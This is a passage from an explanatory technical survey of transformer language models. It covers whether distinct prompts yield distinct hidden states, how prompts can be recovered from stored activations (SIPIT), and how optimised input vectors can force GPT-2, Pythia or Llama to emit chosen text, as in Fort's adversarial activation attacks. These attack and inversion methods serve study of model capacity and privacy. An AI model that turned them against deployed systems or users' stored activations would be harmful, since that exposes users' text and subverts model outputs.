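| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The figure of 0.620 for Llama-3.1-8B conflicts with the same paper's table on quantised weights, which lists 1.274 for the unquantised model. The paper also reports 1.274 for one of Llama's closest pairs, and the layer table lists 1.274 for Mistral, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. Both 0.620 and 1.274 are far above the rounding tolerance.

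The closest pairs were nearly identical texts. For Llama and Mistral, they were typically two Python snippets, one of which had one or a few extra newlines at the end. In GPT-2 small, the minimum distance rose quickly with prompt length at first, then levelled off and showed no sign of falling towards zero up to about 500 tokens.

The minimum distances grow with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues take as a sign that deeper blocks sharpen distinctions between texts. Von Strauss instead attributes the growth to the state vectors getting longer in deeper layers. Dividing the distances by a typical vector length for each layer leaves them roughly constant across depth in Llama-3 and Qwen models.

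Random sampling could miss collisions between closely related prompts, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions in GPT-2 small or Gemma3-1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that number is correct only for Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each starting prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 1.26 billion per prompt, or 12.6 billion for all ten.

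These tests make collisions between ordinary texts look very unlikely. They can't rule out collisions across all possible texts, because there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 has 127 trillion possible prompts of just three tokens. Tests on natural text are also unlikely to find the repeated-token collisions described above.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

If different texts leave different states, we should be able to recover the text from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the states at every position of one layer.

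Suppose the hidden prompt is "The sky is". The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one gives a matching state, which identifies "The". It then keeps "The" in place and tries second tokens until the state at position 2 matches, and so on. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt needs at most 20 × 50,257 trials, about a million.

SIPIT usually tries far fewer tokens because it uses gradient descent to choose candidates. It places a continuous vector at the unknown position, adjusts it to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that vector. Only an actual token can pass the final check, so a poor guess slows the search but doesn't cause an error.

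In a test on GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and 90 of the prompts were meaningful sentences while 10 were random tokens. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. An adapted version of HardPrompts, a gradient-based prompt search, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none of the prompts. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because HardPrompts was designed to find prompts with a similar effect, not to recover exact text. In another test, with 100-token inputs, SIPIT took 107 seconds to recover random tokens and 129 seconds to recover natural sentences from Wikipedia.

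SIPIT's success doesn't directly test the theorem about last-token states, because SIPIT uses the state at every position. At each step it only has to pick one token out of 50,257, given the tokens before it. A simple search using only the last-token state would have to consider about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from that state is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. They also conclude that anyone who stores the states at all positions is effectively storing the user's text. This follows from the algorithm whether or not last-token states are unique.

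An earlier result covered the states at all positions, but only before training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) needed injectivity for an argument about interpretability. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe the paper's theorem, if two texts differ at position $t$, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has different states at that position. For "The sky is" and "The sea is", this means the states at position 2 almost surely differ, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the states at position 3 do.

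Injectivity shows that a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract the text from a network's internal state, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Interpretability researchers sometimes try to match a network's internal states to the steps of a simple algorithm. They test the match by changing the states and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm, under assumptions that include injectivity. In their experiments, such functions matched randomly initialised language models perfectly to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. A state can therefore contain all the information about a text even in a network that has learned nothing.

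### How much rounding the states can take

Whether two states remain distinct after rounding depends on how far apart they were. Von Strauss defines the margin of a set of texts as the smallest distance between any two of their states:

$$m = \min_{s \neq s'} \lVert r(s) - r(s') \rVert$$

If the closest two states are $m$ apart, no two states can meet when each moves by less than $m/2$. At exactly $m/2$, the closest pair can meet at their midpoint. For texts whose closest Llama states are 1.274 apart, an error below 0.637 in each state cannot make any two the same. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT likewise still recovers the prompt if the error in each state is less than half the relevant margin.

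Quantisation is deliberate rounding that saves memory and computation. If it rounds each of $d$ coordinates to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, a coordinate moves by at most $\delta/2$ and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. No collision can occur if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 numbers, so a margin of 1.274 gives a rounding limit of about 0.02. Coarser rounding may still be harmless, because errors in different coordinates rarely combine to move two states directly towards each other.

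Von Strauss tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen models running in a 16-bit format, using 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages, cut to at most 1,024 tokens. At that precision there were no collisions, where different texts produce the same internal state. Rounding the activations (the states themselves) to 8 bits caused none either. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers.

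Rounding the weights has a different effect, because it produces a slightly different network whose states can still take finely spaced values. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in 4 or 8 bits and, unsurprisingly, again found no collisions. They add that quantisation more than doubled the minimum distances, but their table shows smaller increases for two of the three models with 4-bit weights. Llama's minimum rose from 1.274 to 2.281 and Mistral's from 1.136 to 1.748.

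At any fixed precision, some texts must share an internal state once texts are long enough. A GPT-2 state stored as 768 numbers of 16 bits holds 12,288 bits, so it can take at most $2^{12288}$ values. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes $\log_2 50257 \approx 15.62$ bits. A prompt of 786 tokens needs about 12,275 bits, which still fits, but one of 787 tokens needs about 12,291, so from that length on there are more possible prompts than states.

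At 32 bits per number, GPT-2's state holds 24,576 bits, while a full context of 1,024 tokens needs only about 15,992, so collisions are no longer inevitable. Newer models have much longer contexts. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or 16.97 bits per token, and a context of about 128,000 tokens. By the same calculation, collisions are inevitable for texts of 3,863 tokens or more at 16 bits per number, and 7,725 or more at 32 bits.

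This count includes every possible token sequence, nearly all of them gibberish. It doesn't give an example of a collision or show that two readable texts collide. It also doesn't explain the collisions that von Strauss found with 4-bit activations. Even at 4 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers has $2^{16384}$ possible values, far more than the 100,000 texts in the test. Those states collided because they were close together and the rounding was coarse.

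### Texts with nearly equal states

Attention can bring the states of different texts very close together because it averages. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every position, and the value is 1 at each of $n$ repeated tokens and 0 at a final question mark. Its output is $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.990099 for 100 repetitions and 0.990196 for 101. In the common half-precision format, numbers in this range are about 0.0005 apart, so both results round to 0.990234. They remain distinct in a 32-bit format.

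A real transformer has many heads, and most weight tokens unequally, so it can often preserve a difference that one head loses. But *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) proves that certain different sequences can have last-token states arbitrarily close to each other, and that low-precision arithmetic makes the problem worse. The paper connects this to errors in counting and copying. If two states round to the same numbers, the model makes the same next-token predictions for both texts, even when the correct answers differ.

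Von Strauss's measurements on ordinary text are consistent with this. He divides the distance between two states by the number of positions where the texts have different tokens. Among the pairs that are hardest to separate, this ratio shrinks as the context gets longer and as quantisation gets coarser. The theorem holds for all these texts in exact arithmetic, but protection against collisions weakens in practice.

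### From different states to different predictions

The theorem concerns the state before the final layer normalisation. Normalisation removes any constant added to every coordinate, so two states that differ only by such a constant become identical. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself show that different texts give different output distributions, but the method of Nikolaou and colleagues can be extended to show that they do.

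The output probabilities are also analytic functions of the parameters, because normalisation, multiplication by the output matrix $U$ and softmax are all analytic. To show that two texts almost surely get different distributions, we therefore need only one parameter setting that gives them different distributions. In the separating settings described earlier, the two states differ in only one or two coordinates, and they remain different after normalisation. We can then choose one row of $U$ that gives the two normalised states different scores, and set the other rows to zero. The logit for that row's token differs between the texts while the other logits are zero, so the distributions differ. (GPT-2 uses its embedding table as $U$, which requires a slightly different choice of vectors.) Under the theorem's assumptions, different texts almost surely give different output distributions in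 exact arithmetic, both before and after training.

Texts that leave different internal states can still have the same most likely next token. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to each, so that the next token was always "dog". The two closest final-layer states were 3.494 apart in Mistral-7B, 6.227 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.913 in Phi-4-mini. They also compared pairs of translation or arithmetic prompts that had the same answer and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon. Across about 140,000 pairs, the minimum final-layer distance in Llama was 4.202 for translation and 8.245 for arithmetic.

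Under the theorem, a nonsense prompt and a readable one almost surely have different last-token states, even when they yield the same next token.

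## Whether some input exists for any chosen output

Different texts produce different last-token states, but there are only finitely many texts, so almost every list of 768 numbers is a state that no text produces. However, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for any state we choose, some continuous input makes a transformer like GPT-2 produce exactly that state. Making a model generate a chosen text is a different problem because the model has to pick many tokens in sequence, and the amount of information in the input limits how long the text can be.

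### Every state has an input

The proof starts with a single part of a block, where $f$ stands for either attention or the MLP:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The residual term $x$ can be as large as we like, while normalisation limits the size of what $f$ adds. In one dimension this is enough to reach every output, as in the earlier example with a single number. In 768 dimensions we also need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

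We first need a limit on $f$. Normalisation gives every vector a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$ before it applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so

$$\lVert \mathrm{LN}(x) \rVert \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\gamma\rVert + \lVert\beta\rVert$$

for every $x$. A continuous function on a bounded, closed region has a largest value, so there is a number $M$ that the length of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds.

Now choose a target $y$. We want an $x$ with $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) = y$, which is the same as $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. So we define

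$$F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

and look for a point that $F$ leaves in place. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\lVert y\rVert + M$, wherever $x$ is. If $y$ has length 10 and $M$ is 5, for example, $F$ sends every point to within 15 of the origin, so it certainly sends the ball of radius 16 into itself. By Brouwer's theorem there is a point $x^*$ with $F(x^*) = x^*$, and therefore $g(x^*) = y$.

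The argument uses only two properties of normalisation, that it is continuous and that its output is bounded. RMSNorm has both, so the result also covers models like Llama. It needs no assumption about training and holds for every setting of the weights. (For whole transformers, Jiang and Haghtalab claim only that the map is surjective for almost all weights, but their proof has no exceptions.)

Continuity depends on the small constant $\varepsilon$ in the normalisation formula. Jiang and Haghtalab write that omitting it does not change their proofs, but a block on two numbers shows that it can. Suppose $f$ doubles its input, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Without $\varepsilon$, normalisation turns every pair of unequal numbers into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the block always widens the gap between the two numbers by 4. No input then gives (1, 0), whose entries differ by only 1. With GPT-2's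 $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, the normalised values shrink smoothly to zero as the two numbers approach each other, and an input of about (0.5008, 0.4992) gives (1, 0).

The proof extends to a sequence if we join its $n$ vectors into one vector of $nd$ numbers. Normalisation still bounds each piece, so the same ball argument applies, even though attention mixes the positions. For a stack of blocks, we start with the last block and find an input that gives the chosen output. That input becomes the target for the block before it, and we continue back to the first block. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with two such parts each, so this takes 24 steps. Finally, we subtract the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its embeddings.

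We can also leave most of the input as ordinary text. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so if the vectors for "The sky is" stay fixed, the state at the fourth position depends only on the fourth vector, again through a series of steps of the form $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. One free vector after any text can therefore produce any last-token state.

The proof doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, whose output jumps when a vector switches to a different MLP. These jumps could leave gaps in the outputs the model can produce, as the missing $\varepsilon$ did.

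### Attention and MLPs on their own

Without the residual connection, parts of a transformer can miss whole regions of the output space. GELU never returns less than about −0.17. If the first row of the next weight matrix is all positive, the MLP's first output number can't fall below about −0.17 times the sum of that row, plus a bias. Such matrices have positive volume in the space of possible weights, so it isn't true that almost all MLPs are surjective (able to produce every output).

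Attention can fail too, because of the softmax. Suppose that each vector is a single number and that $K = 1$, $Q = -1$ and $V = 1$. The first output $b_1$ is just the first input $a_1$, since position 1 can draw only on itself. If we want $b_1 = 0$, we must set $a_1 = 0$, and the second output is then

$$b_2 = \frac{a_2\,e^{-a_2^2}}{1 + e^{-a_2^2}}$$

The attention weight on $a_2$ falls much faster than $a_2$ grows, so the result never exceeds 0.28 in size and no pair of inputs gives the outputs (0, 1). Jiang and Haghtalab show that some outputs are also unreachable in any dimension, for a set of weights with positive volume. Linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax, doesn't have this problem. With $K = Q = V = 1$, its first output is $a_1^3$, which can be any real number. For the version called retention, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for almost all weights, almost every output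 has an input that produces it.

The order of operations also matters. The original transformer normalised after adding the residual, $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$, so its blocks can output only normalised vectors.

### A newspaper sentence from GPT-2

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2 by searching for inputs one position at a time. They set a target state for each position so that the states would decode to a chosen sentence. They started the first input vector at zero and used 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between the state at position 1 and its target. They then kept that vector fixed and repeated the process for each later position in turn. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, a later vector can't change an earlier state.

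They used 20 sentences from 2025 New York Times articles, up to 37 words long, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. The search succeeded for all 45. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the news sentences can't have been in its training data, which means that getting a model to reproduce a text doesn't prove it was trained on that text. The search took about 10 seconds per token on an A100, a data-centre chip, or about seven minutes for a 40-token sentence.

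The experiment is less remarkable than it sounds, because the experimenter freely chooses 768 numbers for every token of output, and the search doesn't have to hit its target exactly. A state decodes to the right word if it falls anywhere in that word's region of the state space.

It also differs from ordinary text generation, in which each new token becomes the next input. Here, the experimenter chooses a vector for every position, and the software reads one word from the state at each position in a single pass.

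Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails once outputs become inputs in this way. Each part of each block adds a vector of limited length, so the whole network moves the vector at any position by at most some constant $C$. Let $b_1$ be the last-token state of a prompt. To keep the mathematics simple, they feed $b_1$ itself back in as the next input vector and call the resulting state $b_2$. Then

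$$\lVert b_2 - b_1 \rVert \le C$$

If $C$ were 100, no prompt could give two successive states that are 101 apart. When a model generates text, the next input is a token's embedding plus a position vector, so the second state must lie within $C$ of one of finitely many points. This rules out most pairs of states, but it doesn't rule out any particular two-word text, because the regions for both words may well contain states within the limit.

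The theorem doesn't apply to prompts made of real tokens either. Token embeddings all lie in a bounded region, and the network moves them by at most the same constant $C$, so every state that comes from text also lies in a bounded region. Reaching a state outside that region requires input vectors longer than any token's embedding. The proof guarantees an input within $C$ of the chosen state, but that input may not be near the embeddings of any text.

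Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. The obvious method, applying $F$ repeatedly from some starting point, can fail. In the example with two numbers and target (1, 0), it alternates forever between (−1, 2) and (3, −2), apart from tiny effects of $\varepsilon$. Gradient descent worked in all 45 tests, but it isn't guaranteed to work on another target, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that the search may be intractable in the worst case.

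### Which output distributions are possible

A model that can reach every last-token state still can't reach every output distribution. GPT-2 computes its 50,257 logits from a normalised state of 768 numbers, which have only 767 degrees of freedom because normalisation removes the mean. A distribution over 50,257 tokens has 50,256 degrees of freedom, so GPT-2 can produce only a very small part of the possible distributions, whatever the input, a limitation called the softmax bottleneck.

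It is easy to see in a model whose final state is a single number $h$ and whose vocabulary is three tokens, with 1, 0 and −1 as their entries in $U$. The logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$. Since $e^h \cdot e^{-h} = 1$, the three probabilities always satisfy

$$p_1\,p_3 = p_2^2$$

The distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is impossible because the product of the first and third probabilities, 0.16, does not equal the square of the second, 0.04. If the first and third tokens have equal probability, $h$ must be 0 and all three tokens have a probability of one third.

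The middle token in this model can never rank first by itself. If $h$ is positive, the first token wins, and if $h$ is negative, the third does. The reason is that the middle entry, 0, is the average of the other two, so its logit is always the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed both. The same holds in any number of dimensions. If a token's row $u$ in the matrix $U$ is a weighted average of other rows, with positive weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1, then

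$$u \cdot h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(u_j \cdot h) \le \max_j\,(u_j \cdot h)$$

Greedy decoding never chooses such a token, except possibly in a tie. Sampling can still produce it, because softmax gives every token some probability.

Jiang and Haghtalab show that a token can rank first if its row of $U$ has a larger dot product with itself than with any other row. A state that points along that row then favours the token, and the token's probability approaches 1 as the state gets longer. They leave out GPT-2's final layer normalisation, which limits the length of the vector that $U$ multiplies, so in GPT-2 itself a token's maximum probability is somewhat below 1.

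Random rows would almost always meet this condition. If the 768 entries of each row were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a row's dot product with itself would be about 768, while the largest of its 50,256 dot products with other rows would be about 120. Trained rows aren't random, and the tokens most likely to fail the condition have short rows close to the average of the rest.

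### How many tokens one vector can fix

The test on GPT-2 used one free vector for every output token. Fort (2023) asked in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* how many tokens a single vector can determine when the model generates them normally.

Fort took a random context, added freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of its first $a$ tokens, and used up to 300 steps of gradient-based optimisation to make the model continue with $t$ random tokens. A trial succeeded only if greedy decoding gave all $t$ tokens. Short targets nearly always worked and long ones nearly always failed, so he recorded the length at which half of the trials succeeded, $t_{\max}$. It grew in proportion to the number of controlled vectors:

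$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

In Pythia-70M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI, vectors have 512 numbers and $\kappa$ was 24.2. In Pythia-1.4B, $\kappa$ was 128. In the smaller model, putting up to 100 ordinary tokens between the controlled vector and the target had no visible effect. With 2,000 in between, one vector still fixed about 8 tokens.

Fort explains these numbers by counting bits. A vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each holds $dp$ bits. Picking one token out of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so $\kappa$ tokens take $\kappa \log_2 V$. If the experimenter has to control $\chi$ bits of input for every bit of output, then $dp = \chi\kappa\log_2 V$, or

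$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

For $d = 512$ and $p = 16$, a vector holds 8,192 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes 15.6 bits, so 24.2 tokens take about 378. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives $\chi \approx 22$. (Fort's text puts the number of possible vectors at $2^{2048}$, but it should be $2^{8192}$. His table of results uses the correct figure.)

The equation only defines $\chi$. It becomes a law if $\chi$ is the same for different models, so that $\kappa$ depends only on vector size. The evidence for that is mixed. In the abstract, Fort gives a range of about 16 to 25 for $\chi$. This roughly fits the five Pythia models, which range from 15.0 to 25.0, but TinyStories-33M has 28.9 and Microsoft's Phi-1 has 49.0. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same size, but one vector fixes three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B, so something about the weights matters as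 well as the dimension.

Fort argues that small changes to an input can easily change a neural network's output because the input has far more dimensions than the output. An image for a standard classifier has 150,528 numbers, while the classifier has perhaps 1,000 classes. An image can be changed in so many directions that every other class is probably somewhere nearby. If the model instead has to produce a long exact text, there are far more possible outputs than distinct inputs, so most of them can't be produced by any input, nearby or not.

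This hypothesis predicts the straight lines in Fort's results, but so would any account based on counting bits, so the lines don't favour it over those accounts. Fort also placed no limit on the size of the vectors he added. His experiments therefore measure whether a suitable input exists anywhere within the optimiser's reach, while the hypothesis is about inputs close to the original. He leaves tests with small changes to later work.

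### Comparing vectors with real tokens

The bit count also applies to prompts made of real tokens, which hold only about 15.6 bits each. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M by replacing the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. To succeed half the time, he had to replace 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. He averaged these results to about 8 input tokens per output token. Because input and output tokens hold the same number of bits, this makes $\chi$ about 8.3.

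Fort claims in his introduction that vectors and tokens give equally strong control per bit, to within a factor of 2, but the figures in his table differ by a factor of up to 2.6 (21.7 divided by 8.3). The factor is about 1.9 for one-token targets and 2.6 for targets of two or four tokens. That is still close agreement for such a rough theory, given that one vector of this model holds over 500 times as many bits as one token.

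Both figures also depend on the search methods. A better search than replacing tokens one by one would find shorter prompts and lower the 8.3, and longer optimisation could lower the 21.7. Neither can fall below 1 if every target of a given length must be reachable, because there are $V^a$ prompts of $a$ tokens and $V^t$ texts of $t$ tokens. If $t$ is larger than $a$, some texts have no prompt of $a$ tokens.

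### Fitting a chapter into one vector

Much longer outputs are possible in newer models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector at the start of the input and optimised it, without changing the model's weights, until the model predicted a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens (several pages) from novels.

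The reconstruction may be imperfect. The criterion was that the model predict more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text at each step. A passage of 1,568 tokens could therefore contain up to 15 errors, and in ordinary generation, where the model continues from its own output, a single early error might make everything after it wrong.

A model can predict much of an ordinary novel without help, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measure how hard a text is for the model to predict by its total cross-entropy, in bits. If the total was below a threshold specific to the model, one vector was enough to reproduce the text. Above that threshold, the vector reduced the total by about the same number of bits for any text. This explains why Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from novels but only 792 from strings of random words, since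 the vector removed similar amounts from each, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits. Memorisation doesn't explain the result, because fan fiction published after the models' release gave nearly the same numbers.

The table compares these lengths with Fort's. The column for random tokens gives Fort's values of $\kappa$, and the last two columns give the longest texts that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from one vector.

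| Model | Numbers per vector | Random tokens | Random words | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | – | 792 | 1,568 |

Random words are easier to produce than random tokens because the tokenizer splits some words into several pieces, and the later pieces are partly predictable. Llama-3.2-1B did much better than Pythia-1.4B with vectors of the same size. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models can use more of a vector's capacity because they are better trained.

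All these results are well below a vector's capacity in bits. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B holds 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, so the 4,900 bits of surprise it removes are about 7% of its capacity.

More vectors allow longer texts, almost in proportion. With 32 vectors, Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens, which fills its context. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, a little short of 8,192, which is 16 times its single-vector result. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce all of *The Hobbit* from 128 vectors, but they didn't test anything close to that length.

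### Texts that no input can produce

The experiments show that some inputs for long texts exist. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove a limit in the other direction. They assume that the input vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$ and that the model can't distinguish vectors in the same cell of a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ (a measure of precision here, unrelated to the constant in layer normalisation). With $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers, the model can then tell apart at most

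$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

inputs. Greedy decoding gives one continuation for each, so this is also the largest possible number of different continuations.

Suppose the input is a single number between −1 and 1 and the grid spacing is 0.5. The formula then allows at most five distinguishable inputs. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are eight possible three-token outputs, so at least three of them have no input that produces them.

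In general there are $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens, so some are out of reach as soon as

$$n > \frac{d\,\log_2(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 V}\; m$$

The logarithm in the numerator is the number of bits the grid allows per coordinate. If we call it $p$, the right-hand side is $m$ times Fort's formula for $\kappa$ with $\chi = 1$. Beyond this threshold, the share of texts that can have an input shrinks by a factor of $V$ with each additional token. For GPT-2, that share is at most one in 50,257 at one token past the threshold.

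If greedy decoding can't produce a text from any input, sampling can't produce it with a probability above one half either. For a text to have a probability above one half, every token in it must have a probability above one half when the model chooses it. Each token is then the most likely one at its step, so greedy decoding would produce the same text.

Meyer and colleagues tested their threshold using the same kind of optimisation as Kuratov and colleagues, but required an exact match from greedy decoding. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly as the number of vectors increased from one to five. In their abstract, they describe the theoretical bound as tight to within a factor of 10. In their table, the simple version of the bound is between 7.8 and 20.4 times the measured slope, depending on the model. A refined version, which estimates the shape of the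 region that states occupy and the unequal sizes of the tokens' regions, lowers the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the optimisation rather than the models. In slides presented with the paper, Meyer and colleagues report measured slopes of 90 tokens of novel text per vector for Pythia-160M and 111 for Pythia-410M, slightly more than Kuratov and colleagues found. The slides list 45 for Llama-3.2-1B, but the Llama and Gemma values seem to be swapped, so the correct figure may be 138. Even 138 is far below the 512 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from one vector of the same model, though they used a more lenient criterion.

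The theorem doesn't explain why success dropped sharply beyond a certain length in the experiments. Meyer and colleagues treat this drop as the decline their theorem predicts, but it came at a small fraction of the theoretical threshold. At that length, there are still more than enough distinguishable inputs for every text to have a different one, so the cause must lie in how the network uses its inputs or in the search.

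A second theorem applies to prompts of any length, but it needs the stronger assumption that the model can't distinguish two prompts, even very long ones, if their vectors have nearly the same distribution. Under that assumption, only finitely many texts can be produced by any prompt. The theorem's bound on their length is too large to matter in practice. Even with a grid so coarse that each of 768 coordinates takes only two values, it allows texts of roughly $10^{230}$ tokens. Meyer and colleagues connect the theorem to an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. Those strings had to fit in the models' context windows, so a limit this large can't explain the failures.

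### One soft prompt for many texts

So far each vector had to produce one fixed text. The task is usually harder for a soft prompt, because the same vectors must give the right output for many texts that follow them. Fort tested a simple case, in which one set of added vectors had to produce $n$ different targets in $n$ different contexts. The achievable target length fell in proportion to $1/n$, as if a fixed number of bits were divided among the targets.

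There is a second restriction, which comes from attention and not from capacity. Suppose that an attention head gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens of a text. We now put a soft prompt of one vector in front and choose it so that it takes half of the attention. The softmax divides everything by a larger sum, so the two tokens now get 0.3 and 0.2. They are still in the ratio of 3 to 2, and no choice of vector can change that. If $t_i$ was the head's output at position $i$ and the new vector $s$ receives the weight $\alpha$, the output becomes

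$$t_i' = \alpha\,V s + (1 - \alpha)\,t_i$$

The soft prompt can scale down the original output and add a vector in the fixed direction $Vs$, but it can't make the head attend to the second token more than the first.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi identified this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). They conclude that soft prompts can bring out skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it a task that requires new patterns of attention. This is compatible with the surjectivity theorem, in which the experimenter chooses an input for each output separately and doesn't need the same vectors to work for other text. The restriction is exact only within a single layer. In a deeper network, the added term changes the vectors that the next layer compares, so a soft prompt can indirectly shift attention between tokens in that layer.

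## How optimisation finds these inputs, and how far they lie from text

Fort, Kuratov and colleagues, and Badger all found their inputs by gradient descent on the vectors, keeping the network's weights fixed. Translating such vectors back into tokens usually produces gibberish. The search method and the translation can explain much of this gibberish, though Badger concluded that trained language models can't tell gibberish from English.

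### The search, step by step

*Sentence Representation with Language Models* describes a search on GPT-2 for the five-token sentence "The sky is blue." Badger runs the sentence through the network, then tries to recover it from the output alone.

The search starts from five vectors of random numbers with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, settings that Badger took over from work on images. If $e$ stands for the sentence's embeddings, $O$ for the network and $e_n$ for the vectors after $n$ steps, each step is

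$$e_{n+1} = e_n - \eta\,\nabla_{e_n}\lVert O(e_n) - O(e)\rVert_1$$

The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs. The step size $\eta$ falls steadily to a tenth of its starting value.

The outputs never match exactly, so the search needs a standard for a close match. Badger adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the sentence's real embeddings and measures how far the output moves. This noise typically leaves GPT-2's decoded text unchanged. A search succeeds if its output is closer to the target than the noisy embeddings' output is.

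The last step is projection to tokens. Badger subtracts the position vectors and gives every token $j$ in the vocabulary a score at each position $i$:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (e_i - P_i)^{\top}\,(E^{\top}E)^{-1}E_j$$

The score is a dot product with the token's embedding, adjusted by an inverse matrix that gives extra weight to directions in which token embeddings vary little. Badger then prints the token with the highest score. According to his follow-up page, *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, a real GPT-2 embedding scores about 0.01 for its own token and typically 0.001 or less for others.

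Other researchers pick the token at the smallest distance or with the largest unadjusted dot product, and the choice of rule can change which token is picked. Suppose that token A has the embedding (1, 0), token B has (3, 3), and a search returns (1.2, 0.2). A is closer, at a distance of 0.28, but B has the larger dot product, 4.2 against 1.2. All these rules depend only on the vector and the embedding table, not on what the network does with the chosen token.

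### What came back from GPT-2

Badger tried to recover "The sky is blue." from networks of different depths, before and after training:

| Model | Blocks | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 1 (a few hundred steps) | `Lime Lime is blueactly` |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 1 (more steps) | `Terr sky is blue.` |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 1 (1,000 steps or more) | `The sky is blue.` in some runs |
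| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 | `The sky is tragedies.` |
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 12 | `coastline DVDs isIGHTweak` |
| GPT-2 XL, trained | 12 | `iets largeDownloadnatureconservancy".[twitter` |
| GPT-2 XL, trained | 24 | `Marketable (" Dragonboundju.>>` |
| GPT-2 XL, trained | 48 | `COURisphere Dragonboundheit\<` |

Optimisation often recovers the sentence, or something close to it, from an untrained network with one block, and recovery gets worse with depth. It recovers nothing readable from trained networks at any depth in the table. The two halves of the table use models of different sizes, but Badger also compared an untrained and a trained block of GPT-2 small on the target "This is a prompt sentence." The untrained block gave "This together a prompt sentence." and the trained one gave "PsyNetMessage▬▬ MarketablePsyNetMessagePsyNetMessage".

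Training also made the search harder. With the output matrix $U$ attached, the search took about a hundred times as many steps on a trained GPT-2 as on an untrained one, and it often failed to meet Badger's standard in any practical time. Removing $U$ cut the number of steps for a single trained block more than 100-fold, but the recovered text was still unreadable.

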